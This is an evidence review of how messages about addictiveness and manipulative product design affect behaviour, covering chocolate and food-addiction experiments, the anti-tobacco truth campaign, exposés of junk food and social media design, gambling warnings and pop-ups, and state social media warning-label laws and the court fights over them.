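In the study of 164 students, Meng also asked before the tasting how much control students felt over eating chocolate. Those who had read that chocolate is addictive rated their control at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and students who felt less control ate more. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because a strong liking for chocolate could both lower someone's sense of control and make them eat more. In a further study, Meng tried to raise perceived control directly. Students who wrote about a time when they had controlled their eating then ate 16.3 g of M&Ms, compared with 27.2 g for students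 who wrote about their classes. But writing about controlling their eating may just have reminded students that they wanted to eat less.

The article that called chocolate addictive also said that cutting back can cause something like withdrawal and drastically increase the desire for chocolate, which gives readers a reason not to hold back. In both M&M studies in the table, the comparison group had not read about chocolate, so simply reading about it may also have made people want it more. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another study the comparison group read that chocolate is *not* addictive and still ate fewer M&Ms than the group that read that it is (21 on average, against 33). However, that study also reports an average of 5.51 on a scale it describes as running from 1 to 5, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

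The social media study is the most relevant to engineered compulsive products, but also the weakest. Meng recruited 146 Android users, but only 41 completed both parts correctly. The warned group used social media on their phones for almost an hour more that week, though the data are compatible with anything from about 1.4 hours less to 3.3 hours more. Reliably detecting a difference of the size Meng observed would take roughly 250 people per group, and these groups had 19 and 22. In the abstract, Meng lists social media among the activities that people increased after hearing that they were addictive, but says in the discussion chapter that the difference was not significant.

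Ruddock, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) found the opposite effect on eating in *Believing in food addiction*. They gave women fake test results showing a high or low tendency toward food addiction, then offered them crisps and chocolate. Women told they had scored high ate an average of 163 calories, compared with 261 for those told they had scored low. In a second experiment, women told they had scored high also ate less than those told their score was average. The high-score group worried more about their eating and ended the tasting about two minutes sooner, but did not rate their self-control any lower.

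Meng's students read that a food was addictive, while Ruddock and colleagues told women that they personally were prone to addiction. A personal result may lead people to avoid temptation, although some of the women may have eaten less because they knew the experimenter had seen their score. Ruddock and colleagues also cite an earlier study closer to Meng's, in which researchers changed people's beliefs about whether food addiction exists and saw no clear effect on how much those people ate. The experiments do not establish that calling a food addictive makes people eat more of it. They also lasted a single session, with free snacks, so we can learn little from them about a product that someone uses every day for years.

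### Instagram users who feel addicted

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most heavy social media use is a habit. Their 2025 study examined how the addiction label affects Instagram users, and Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarizes the results. In a survey of 380 American adults who used Instagram, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to it, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2%, about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

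Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media have contributed to this gap. They found 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 that used "social media habit". People are therefore more likely to come across the first description, but the count does not show that reading it changed how they saw themselves.

Whether users overestimate their addiction also depends on where researchers set the threshold. *Social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis in which estimates of prevalence ranged from 0% to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% or 25% depending on how strict the criteria were. By the loosest criteria, 18% would not look like an overestimate. The survey also included no teenagers, and the average participant was 44. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist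 Esther Rincón says that clinicians are seeing very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram and usually seek help for something else. Some people with the worst problems may therefore underestimate them, even if the average adult overestimates theirs.

Anderson and Wood then ran an experiment with 824 other adults who used Instagram. As Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* describes, one group read that their use might be addictive, in language drawn from a US Surgeon General's warning, and then answered questions about their control over it. The other group answered the questions first. Those who had read about addiction felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more for their overuse.

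For a social media app, the experiment supports the first step of the rival account, that the word "addiction" lowers perceived control. Meng's social media study had recorded only time spent, not perceived control. But Anderson and Wood didn't measure how much people used the app afterward. According to Nautilus, the group that read about addiction also wanted more strongly to use Instagram less. A person who feels less able to cut back but more eager to do so could end up using the app more, less or the same amount. To test the effect on use, researchers would need to repeat the experiment and log people's use for several weeks.

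### What people gain from calling it an addiction

Defenders of the word reply that it can bring people to treatment and relieve them of shame. Smokers who think that quitting takes only willpower may see each failure as a personal weakness, while those who think they are addicted have a reason to try medication or counselling.

A survey of 12,700 smokers in England gives this reply some support. In *Perceived addiction to smoking and associations with motivation to stop* (Perski, Herd and colleagues, 2019), 36% of them said they were addicted. These smokers were more motivated to stop than the others, and their odds of having tried to quit in the past year were 43% higher. Among the 2,796 people who answered again six months later, there was no clear difference between the two groups in how likely they were to have tried to quit since, or in how likely those who tried were to have succeeded.

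These results do not fit well with the idea that smokers who feel addicted stop trying to quit. But they do not show that the feeling helps, because failed attempts to quit may have convinced people that they were addicted. Only about a fifth of the original sample answered the second survey, and the results for later quit attempts and success are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The evidence on shame is mixed. Ruddock and colleagues mention members of Overeaters Anonymous who felt more responsible for their eating after they acknowledged an addiction to food. But the Instagram users who read about addiction blamed themselves more. Feeling less shame may also give people less reason to change. *Food Addiction Beliefs Amongst the Lay Public* describes experiments in which overweight people who read that obesity is a disease felt less dissatisfied with their bodies and then chose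 higher-calorie food.

Whether lower perceived control is a bad thing depends on how much control people really have. Meng accepts that a warning about heroin may bring users' confidence closer to the truth and lead them to seek help. The same reasoning applies to the smokers who overestimated their chances of abstaining by nearly 100%, since a warning that lowered their confidence would have made their predictions more accurate. But someone who could easily put their phone away and believes they are addicted to it already underestimates their control.

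Calling a product addictive may also lead people to practical advice. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* examined 23 leading websites on the subject and found that 17 offered ways to treat it or cut back, although only nine mentioned that the label is disputed. Such advice could correct another mistake that smokers make. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) found that smokers did not expect a period of paid abstinence to make it easier to abstain later, and did not notice even after it had. A warning could tell smokers both that quitting is harder than they think and that it gets easier with time away from cigarettes.

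## Knowing that a product was designed to exploit its users

A message about a product's design describes what a company is trying to do to the user, while warnings about harm and addiction describe a risk. Supporters of such messages think the difference matters most for teenagers, who may hear a health warning as one more order from an adult.

In a presentation, Vallone (2022), the research chief of the non-profit Truth Initiative, explains the reasoning behind messages about the tobacco industry. Teenagers want independence, respect and a chance to take risks, and smoking is a quick way to feel in control. Slogans such as "Just Say No" sound preachy and controlling, which makes smoking the rebellious choice. Messages about the industry are meant to make refusing the rebellious choice instead. A 15-year-old who refuses a cigarette after reading a tobacco company's memo about the need for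 "replacement smokers" is defying the company rather than obeying a teacher.

Learning that a product was designed to exploit its users can reduce teenagers' use only if they believe the company is manipulating them, resent it, and see using less as a way to act on that resentment.

### The "truth" campaign

Truth Initiative, then called the American Legacy Foundation, launched its national "truth" campaign in 2000 with money from a 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and US states. Lawsuits had also forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, which the campaign drew on. One advertisement described Project SCUM, R.J. Reynolds's own name for its 1990s plan to sell cigarettes to gay men and homeless people in San Francisco. In another, young people piled up 1,200 body bags outside the headquarters of Philip Morris to represent a day's deaths from tobacco. The advertisements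 avoided telling young people not to smoke, according to Newswise.

In the best-known evaluation, published in 2005, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues used national surveys of about 50,000 students each spring to compare smoking in places where the advertisements ran more often and less often. The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers attributed about 22% of that decline, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, to the campaign. A later study by Farrelly's group, which followed people aged 12 to 17 in 1997, estimated that the campaign kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004, according to the review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*.

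Cigarettes also became much more expensive in these years. The major companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, when they signed the settlement, and many states later raised their cigarette taxes. Youth smoking had already been falling since the mid-1990s, as the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids acknowledges. A simple comparison of smoking before and after the launch would therefore overstate the campaign's effect. Comparing places with more and less advertising partly solves this problem, because a national price rise affects all of them. Farrelly and colleagues also adjusted for cigarette prices in each state.

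But the places that saw more advertisements may have differed in other ways. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* that rural areas generally have more smokers, so a campaign that reaches those areas less often can look effective when it is not. The 2005 evaluation adjusted for population size and education, which should reduce this bias but may not eliminate it.

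Davis and colleagues drew on a study that was meant to settle the matter by randomly choosing which of seven communities would get extra "truth" advertising and surveying about 35,000 students across them. The extra advertising had no significant effect on any outcome of interest, but the test was weak because only two communities received it and students there were only slightly more aware of the campaign.

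Davis and colleagues therefore compared students by how often they recalled seeing the advertisements. They did the same for "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002, in which wholesome teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. The table compares students who recalled seeing each campaign often with students who recalled seeing it rarely or not at all.

| Outcome by the final survey | Odds with high recall of "truth" | Odds with high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" |
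| --- | --- | --- |
| Intends to smoke soon | 52% lower | 76% higher |
| Expects to smoke in five years | 38% lower | No clear difference |
| Has started smoking | 25% lower | No clear difference |
| Has started smoking on most days | 27% lower | No clear difference |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Students who dislike smoking may remember anti-smoking advertisements better, although Davis and colleagues found that smokers and non-smokers recalled the campaigns about equally. Only 47% of the students completed all three surveys. One of the four authors worked for the foundation that ran "truth".

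The common claim that "Think. Don't Smoke" backfired rests, in this study, on one of five measures of intention, and only 7% of students had high recall of the campaign. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who remembered it well were more likely to disapprove of smoking. It is safer to conclude that the campaign did not prevent smoking. The contrast with the "truth" campaign also does not prove that exposing an industry works better than giving advice, because the company behind "Think. Don't Smoke" made money when its advice failed and may have chosen messages that were less likely to work.

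It is also hard to say which part of the "truth" campaign was responsible for any effect. Truth Initiative's *3 lessons from the truth® campaign* describes advertisements that combine the health consequences of tobacco with the industry's marketing tactics. Students who remembered the campaign well were more likely to think that cigarette companies try to recruit young people, but also much more likely to think that smoking a pack a day is harmful. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) also linked a later FDA campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke. That campaign focused on damage to health and appearance and on loss of control, so exposing the industry may not be essential.

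Any effect may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adjusted for cigarette prices and found that 18-year-olds in places with more "truth" and state advertising were no less likely to start smoking by 19 or 20. Many people who would ever smoke had already started by 18, so the result may not hold for younger teenagers. Florida ran its own "truth" campaign from 1998. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reports that youth smoking there was still falling in 2004, after the campaign had ended, but had risen by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. Without a comparison state, this is at best weak evidence that the campaign's effect faded.

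### Exposing food marketing in schools

Experiments in schools avoid many of these problems because researchers can randomly assign the messages. The psychologist Christopher Bryan and colleagues ran two with eighth graders (about 13 or 14 years old) in Texas. Bownds (2016) summarizes the first, which had 536 participants. Some students read an exposé about food companies that engineer and market junk food to hook customers, use deceptive labels, and target young children and the poor. Others read ordinary health education material. The next day, in a seemingly unrelated setting, students who had read the exposé chose fewer unhealthy snacks and more often picked water over sugary drinks.

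In the second experiment, published in 2019, students who read the exposé also did an exercise called "Make It True", in which they wrote corrections over food advertisements on an iPad. The researchers then spent three months tracking students' purchases in the school cafeteria. UT Austin's *Teens' Appetite for Rebellion Can Counter Their Appetite for Junk Food* (2019) reports that boys in the exposé group bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks per day than boys who got health education.

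This study is some of the best evidence for the approach because the researchers recorded purchases instead of asking students what they ate. The exposé also described junk food as addictive, yet boys bought less of it, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory that calling a product addictive makes people stop trying to resist it. The cafeteria records do not include what students bought elsewhere, such as on the way home.

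Girls bought about the same amount of junk food whether they read the exposé or the nutrition material. Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* gives two possible explanations. The lessons may both have failed to change what girls bought, or both may have worked, the nutrition lesson because its mention of calories triggered social pressure to be thin. The experiment had no group without a lesson, so it cannot show which is right. The exposé gave girls, like boys, a more negative gut reaction to junk food marketing, but the two groups of girls still bought similar amounts, so a change in feeling is not enough to predict a difference in behaviour.

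*Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) reports a later Spanish trial with 592 adolescents, which used one 50-minute session, half the length of the original. The session did not reduce how much unhealthy food students said they ate. A week later, those who had received it reported eating more fruit and vegetables than the control group. The estimates imply a difference of about a quarter of a portion a day, which had disappeared by three months.

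The shorter lesson may explain the difference from Texas, as may the cruder measure, which was just two questions about unhealthy food and drink. The Texas result could also be partly luck, because it comes from one sample of students and the 31% reduction applies only to boys. It is reasonable to think that an exposé can change what some teenagers eat for a few months, but not to count on a reduction of a third until someone repeats the full version and records purchases again.

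### Exposing the design of social media

Brian Galla, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues adapted the method to social media. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. One group read about the benefits of avoiding social media. A second group read about techniques that companies use to hold attention, such as endless scrolling and the slot-machine feel of refreshing a feed. The second group's text also presented cutting back as part of a movement to make companies treat people better. A third group read nothing.

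Students who read about the techniques were more motivated to control their use than either other group. Education Week (2021) reports that they were also more willing to install an app that monitors their time than students given the traditional message. In the second experiment, they were still more aware of the designs three months later. All of these results measure attitudes or knowledge.

The evidence on use is much weaker. According to Pittwire's *Brian Galla wants to help your teen kick their Instagram habit* (2021), girls who read about the techniques later reported spending less time on social media than girls who read nothing. That comparison cannot show that learning about the techniques made the difference, because any advice to cut back might have had the same effect. Self-reported media use also matches logged use poorly, and a girl who has just learned to disapprove of Instagram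 has a reason to report using it less.

Galla suggests that girls responded more because social media plays a larger part in their lives. That is plausible, but the food exposé used a similar message and had its clearest effect on boys, so chance is a serious alternative to any explanation based on gender.

Alshakhsi, Al‐Thani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, taught students to resist the persuasion techniques used on social media. The study included 50 students aged 11 to 15 at an international school in Qatar. Over two sessions, two groups read stories about overuse that illustrated principles of persuasion, such as scarcity (a post that will soon disappear) and social proof (a count of likes). One group received advice on how to respond, and the other came up with its own. A third group had no lessons.

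The group that devised its own responses improved from 21.3 to 17.9 on a questionnaire about problematic use, scored from 9 to 45. The group that received advice improved less, and its change was not statistically significant. The control group barely changed, but it had only ten students, who were on average more than a year older than the others. The lessons had taught students to recognize the same nine symptoms that the questionnaire asked about, so they may have learned which answers looked healthy. The study did not record use, and Alshakhsi and colleagues call it preliminary.

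This kind of message reached its largest audience by far through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former technology insiders explain how social media companies compete for attention. *The dilemma*, a page on the film's website, reports an audience of 38 million in the first four weeks. *Awareness in Action*, from the Center for Humane Technology, which helped make the film, credits it with starting a global conversation. Neither claim is evidence about whether viewers used social media less. Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia website, describes viewers who announced on Twitter that they would delete their accounts, and says many then found it hard to give up something they used to keep in touch with friends and family. This is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the film changing intentions more than habits.

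### Resenting a company and still using its product

People who distrust cigarette companies tend to smoke less. The review of smoking initiation describes a survey in which young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry had 60% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies lie. People with such beliefs tended to have a worse opinion of the industry and to have progressed less toward regular smoking. Some of this link may reflect the effect of smoking on people's views of the industry, since smokers have a motive to think well of the company that makes their cigarettes.

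People who are hostile to social media often use it heavily anyway. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, cites a Harris Poll in which nearly half of Gen Z respondents wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, although they used them for several hours a day. Like the students who would have paid to have TikTok shut down, they may stay because their friends do. Adolescents interviewed for *How do Norwegian adolescents experience the role of social media* held many negative views of social media but were still highly motivated to use it because they enjoyed parts of it. The researchers advised against relying on young people to regulate themselves.

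One problem with the comparison to "truth" is that the strongest evidence for that campaign concerns teenagers who had not started smoking, and who could defy the industry by continuing not to smoke. A message about Instagram mostly reaches people who already use it every day. They would have to break a habit, and they also face the peer pressure to be constantly online that *A 'Control Model' of Social Media Engagement in Adolescence* describes. Leaving the group chat mainly makes a teenager harder for friends to reach, so it is less likely to impress them than refusing a cigarette.

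Giving the message to a whole group of friends might help, since they could cut back together. The Spanish food trial came close to testing this, because the researchers assigned entire classes to the same lesson. Students still said they ate junk food partly because of their friends and partly because it tastes better.

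## Warnings shown during use: gambling messages and social media pop-ups

A student who reads an exposé of social media design in class has to remember it later, at home, with a phone in hand. A warning shown during use relies less on memory because it appears while people are choosing whether to place another bet or watch another video. It might therefore help even those who already know all the information in it.

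People often know something without having it in mind. A gambler may be able to explain why slot machines make money for their owners, but think only of the next spin while playing. A message on the screen could remind them of what they know at that moment.

The message also interrupts play, which may have an effect of its own. Gambling machines in Australia, Canada and New Zealand pause play to tell people that they have been gambling continuously for a set time. *How Does Response Inhibition Influence Decision Making When Gambling?* suggests that these pop-ups may make players actively decide whether to continue, and notes that even a break without information changes some aspects of betting. So if people gamble less after a pop-up, the information in it may have contributed little.

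Repetition could undo these advantages. Picture warnings on cigarette packs lose some of their effect over the years, and someone who sees the same pop-up every night may learn to close it without reading it. *A Perspective on Age Restrictions and Other Harm Reduction Approaches*, however, reports that gamblers do not appear to become desensitized to multiple warnings. But it also reports that few studies have tested warnings in real gambling settings, where a regular player might see the same message hundreds of times.

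### Slogans shown beside the bet

The gambling industry created Britain's best-known gambling warning. In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, then four of the country's largest gambling companies, formed the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. *When the Fun Stops, Stop* describes the campaign the group began in 2015 around the slogan of the same name.

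To follow the slogan, gamblers must notice that they are no longer enjoying themselves and then stop. It contains no information about odds or losses. Someone trying to win back the rent money may no longer be having fun but still have a strong reason to continue.

In 2022 the psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues published three experiments on whether the slogan changes betting while it is on the screen. Gamblers in the UK could bet real money in conditions designed to resemble online gambling. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* summarizes the results.

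In the first experiment, 506 people could bet on football matches. Those who saw the slogan placed 41.3% of the bets available to them, compared with 37.8% for those who did not. In the second, 1,500 people played virtual roulette. People who saw a yellow version of the slogan bet 3.64% more of their remaining funds than people who saw no slogan, though the data are also compatible with no difference. A black-and-white version had no credible effect. The third experiment used football bets again, with 502 people in the slogan group, and there was again no credible difference.

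These results are weak evidence that the slogan encourages betting, since the gap in the first experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), but they are better evidence that it does little to reduce betting. The 95% interval for the odds ratio in that experiment runs from 0.93 to 1.61. Even the most favourable value would cut the odds of placing a bet by only 7%, which would have lowered the share of bets placed from 37.8% to about 36%.

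An online experiment cannot show whether seeing the slogan for years makes people more cautious, or whether it helps someone who has been losing all evening. But the slogan is meant to change what people do as soon as they see it, and the experiments tested whether it does.

The industry later adopted a new slogan, "Take time to think". Newall's group tested it in another online experiment and found no credible evidence that it reduced gambling either.

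Australia uses blunter wording than Britain. Since 2023 it has required online betting companies to replace "Gamble responsibly" with taglines including "Chances are you're about to lose" and "What's gambling really costing you?" These mention losing, which neither British slogan does. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons on wording such messages from other kinds of gambling and from public health.

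The article on age restrictions describes research in which warnings gave the odds of winning to correct irrational beliefs, but gambling did not change significantly. If exact odds do not change behaviour, a tagline with roughly the same message will probably have to work through its tone or timing.

### Pop-ups that interrupt play

A static message at the edge of a screen is easy to miss. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a laboratory study in which Monaghan and Blaszczynski showed 92 undergraduates messages on gambling machines. Unprompted, 83% of participants could recall what a pop-up had said, compared with 15.6% for a static message. People have to notice a warning before it can change their behaviour, and if recall is a fair guide to noticing, about five times as many people notice a pop-up as a static message.

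The later steps are harder to achieve. The same review describes an experiment by Cloutier and colleagues, who screened 768 people and chose the 40 undergraduates with the strongest illusions of control over gambling. In a room made to look like a bar, participants played video lottery machines that either displayed messages correcting their mistaken beliefs or paused without a message. The messages reduced mistaken beliefs more than the pauses did, but neither had a detectable effect on gambling. With only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

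A 2021 meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues pooled 18 studies of gambling pop-ups and found moderate effects, about 0.4 standard deviations on beliefs and 0.5 on behaviour. These results are better than those of the British experiments but do not contradict them, because a pop-up that halts play is a stronger intervention than a slogan beside the bet. However, much of this research took place in laboratories over short periods, often with students. Students gambling with an experimenter's money have little reason to ignore a message that suggests stopping, and they can probably guess what result the experimenter wants.

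Effects in real play are much smaller. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported on an online casino that showed slot players a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. When the message only gave the number of games played and asked whether the player wanted to continue, 0.67% of sessions ended there. This rose to 1.39% with a longer version, which included the facts that few people play that many games and that the chance of winning does not rise with time. The rate of stopping doubled, but the increase was only about seven sessions in every 1,000. The casino also changed the message for everyone at once, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the difference.

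People who play 1,000 games in one sitting are probably among the hardest to stop. An earlier pop-up might have ended more sessions, but it would also have interrupted many people who were about to stop anyway.

Messages about a player's own losses may do more than general ones, because they are harder to dismiss as meant for somebody else. In a randomized trial published in 2019, Jonsson and colleagues contacted some of the highest-spending customers of Norway's state gambling company and told them how much they had spent. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by 29% among customers who received a telephone call, by 15% among those who received a letter, and by 3% among those who received neither. The letter is the better test of information, since a call also involves a conversation. Neither the calls nor the letters came during play, which suggests that making a message specific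 to the person can matter more than delivering it at the right moment, although no single trial compared the two.

### How young people rate social media warnings

Pop-ups for social media became a political cause in June 2024, when Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, wrote a New York Times article calling for warning labels on the apps. Ratnam (2026), in *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front in Battle*, reports that Murthy relied on tobacco research showing that labels can raise awareness and change behaviour. Murthy also cited a survey in which 76% of respondents said an official warning would lead them to restrict or monitor their children's social media use.

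That survey measured what parents said they would do, and it suggests a warning aimed at parents, whereas lawmakers have chosen pop-ups shown to users. Parents could hear about a Surgeon General's warning in the news, but they would see a pop-up on a teenager's phone only if they happened to be looking at the screen.

The most direct evidence on what such a pop-up should say comes from a study published in September 2026 by Anna Grummon, a Stanford paediatrics researcher, and colleagues. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* describes an online survey of 1,012 people, about half aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 29. Each participant saw 15 messages in random order, laid out as they might appear on Instagram. HealthDay's *social media warnings could discourage use among teens young adults* (2026) lists 13 health warnings, one suggestion to take a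 break from the screen, and one control message about seatbelts.

Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it increased their awareness of the harms. They rated every warning above the control. Warnings about depression and anxiety, or about mental health in general, scored highest. Teenagers and young adults gave similar ratings.

Except for those about addiction, the warnings that mentioned health effects also did better than the suggestion to take a break. This exception matches the ratings in the cannabis study. Grummon suspects that the mental health messages did well because people could picture those harms affecting them or their friends. By that reasoning, addiction may be harder to picture, or may sound exaggerated to someone who enjoys the app.

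A control message about seatbelts gives nobody a reason to use Instagram less, so a warning only had to mention social media to score better on the first question. The break suggestion is a more useful comparison because it resembles a message that TikTok already shows. Participants also rated all 15 messages one after another, so they could easily see which answers made sense.

The study did not measure use. Thomas Robinson, its senior author, says that participants felt the warnings would reduce their social media use, but this shows only how effective they thought the messages were. The finding on awareness also relies on participants' own judgment, because they estimated how much a message had taught them instead of taking a test. The researchers plan to examine next whether warnings change use. Grummon points out that evidence from cigarette labels may not apply to pop-ups, because a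 printed label stays on the product while a pop-up comes and goes.

Other experts are more sceptical. Ratnam quotes Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist at Northeastern University, who says that teenagers have probably already heard that heavy use can be harmful and that experiments have found such labels ineffective, especially online. One of her examples is a 2017 French law that requires a label on advertisements with digitally altered models. People still compare themselves with the pictures. The example is only partly relevant, because the French label marks an image as unrealistic and is not a warning against looking at it. Julie Frumin, a therapist in California who campaigned for the state's law, replies that a warning can be a powerful reminder even for young people who know about the research.

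A warning shown only to minors could also make an app more attractive. The article on age restrictions mentions a study of students aged 14 to 17 in which age-related labels on highly caffeinated products were ineffective. It also reports that labels have sometimes made products, including video games, more appealing. Grummon's ratings would be unlikely to detect this, because they measured only how much a message discouraged people.

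### What four states require

California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York have passed laws requiring warnings on social media. Bloomberg Law's *States Move to Add Mental Health Warning Labels to Social Media* (2025) reports that the idea gained support after courts blocked laws on age verification and parental consent. A label seemed milder because it leaves everyone free to use the app.

The laws differ most in when the warning appears. The table shows each law's status in early December 2026. NetChoice, a trade group representing companies including Meta and Google, has sued all four states.

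| State | When the warning appears | Start date | Position in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | At first use each day, after three hours, then every hour | January 1, 2027 | NetChoice sued in autumn 2026 |
| Colorado | After an hour's use in 24 hours, or between 10 pm and 6 am | Planned for January 2026 | Blocked since November 2025; the state dropped its appeal in December 2026 |
| Minnesota | At every visit | July 1, 2026 | In force, but the state agreed not to enforce it immediately; it has asked the judge to dismiss the case |
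| New York | At first use of an addictive feature, then periodically | Not yet in force | NetChoice sued in November 2026 |

California's law is the most detailed. Ratnam describes a black box for users under 17 that covers at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless the user closes it. After three hours on an app, the box fills three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot close it. The text says that social media may benefit some young users, but that the Surgeon General has warned that it is "associated with significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe".

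Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the law's sponsor, says American teenagers average 4.8 hours of social media a day. A teenager who spent all that time on one app would see three warnings a day, or more than 1,000 a year. But one who divided it equally among three apps would spend 1.6 hours on each and never see the large warning, so the strictest part of the law would miss some heavy users.

The 30-second box warns users but also adds friction, a delay that leaves them free to continue. If use fell after three hours, researchers could not tell whether the message or the delay was responsible unless they also tested a blank 30-second screen.

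A Colorado law gives social media companies two options. *WLF Urges Tenth Circuit to Reject Colorado's Effort to Dilute First Amendment* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law, describes them as promoting the state's preferred research on children's social media use or regularly prompting underage users to stop. A summary of the court case, *NetChoice v. Weiser*, lists when users under 18 would see a warning, including late at night. The late-night warning most closely fits the argument for well-timed warnings, because it reaches people in bed with their phones.

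Minnesota's warning appears at the start of each visit, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports, and adults see it too. NetChoice (2026) objects that people must affirm that they understand the warning before they can see any content. Someone who opens an app 30 times a day would have to affirm this almost 11,000 times a year, more often than a pack-a-day smoker could see the label on their cigarettes. Of the four schedules, this one seems the most likely to lead people to click through the warning automatically.

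New York's law applies to platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) describes the required labels as warnings about addictive features. If New York words them that way, they will address the subject that young people rated least persuasive among the health warnings. The ratings are a reason to test such a label against one about depression or anxiety first, though they do not prove that it would fail.

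### Whether a state can make a platform carry its warning

The outcome of the lawsuits depends on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. When a law dictates the content of someone's speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. Much of the dispute is about which test applies to a social media warning.

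NetChoice argues for the strict test. It contends that a social media site publishes speech, so a compulsory warning there resembles one printed on a book jacket or shown before a film. MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) quotes its argument that Colorado may publicize its own views but "cannot conscript websites into parroting that message". NetChoice (2025) proposes that states instead publicize parental controls and teach digital literacy. These are also ways to raise awareness, but they would usually reach people before they open the app.

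Colorado replies that it is regulating commerce. MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026) quotes the state's claim that companies need only disclose "factual, research-based information" about the health effects of their own products. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups sided against it. MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) quotes them calling the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial".

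Judge William Martínez blocked the Colorado requirement in November 2025 while NetChoice's lawsuit continued. Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025) reports that he thought the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. He called the state's goal laudable but held that Colorado could not pursue it by making companies deliver its message. Colorado appealed, then dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). The injunction stands, and the appeals court will not use this case to decide which test applies.

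Minnesota makes a similar argument about commercial speech and adds a comparison with tobacco. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses social media companies of assuring the public that their platforms are safe despite knowing otherwise, as cigarette companies once did, and says that the law "minimally regulates" them. MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026) reports the state's claim that the law is unlikely to discourage speech. Unlike Colorado, Minnesota did not lose at the outset. MPR News (2026) reports that the judge took no action to block the law before it began, and that the attorney general's office agreed to delay enforcement to give the court time.

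Challengers make the same compelled-speech argument in the newer cases. Bilyk (2026) covers the challenge to California's law in *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*. NetChoice cites the Colorado injunction in its suit against New York, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

The tobacco comparison is weakest on the evidence of harm. Researchers agree that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but they still disagree about how far social media itself causes poor mental health. Wendy Parmet, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Ratnam that states will probably have to prove the harm in court, and that this will be difficult because the algorithms keep changing.

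Careful wording may help a warning survive a legal challenge. One message in Grummon's study stated that social media causes sleep problems, a claim a company could contest. California's text mostly reports what the Surgeon General has warned, and Robinson says its drafters meant it to survive legal scrutiny. Young people rated California's text about as highly as the other health warnings, although it is longer and more complicated. The available evidence suggests that cautious wording makes a warning little less persuasive.

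If a court asks whether the warnings reduce use, states have less evidence to offer, because ratings don't measure use. Colorado partly avoided that question by describing its aim as providing information. *The Attorney General's Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) says the law was meant to give children evidence-based information about how social media affects their health. The FDA had described the aim of its graphic cigarette warnings the same way.

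California's law could provide better evidence if the courts let it take effect. It covers only users under 17, so researchers could compare the logged use of people just below that age with that of people just above it, who are similar in most other ways but would not see the warning. Researchers would need the companies to share the logs, and would have to allow for teenagers who lie about their age.

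## Who has to know: opioid and drug campaigns aimed at the public, patients and prescribers

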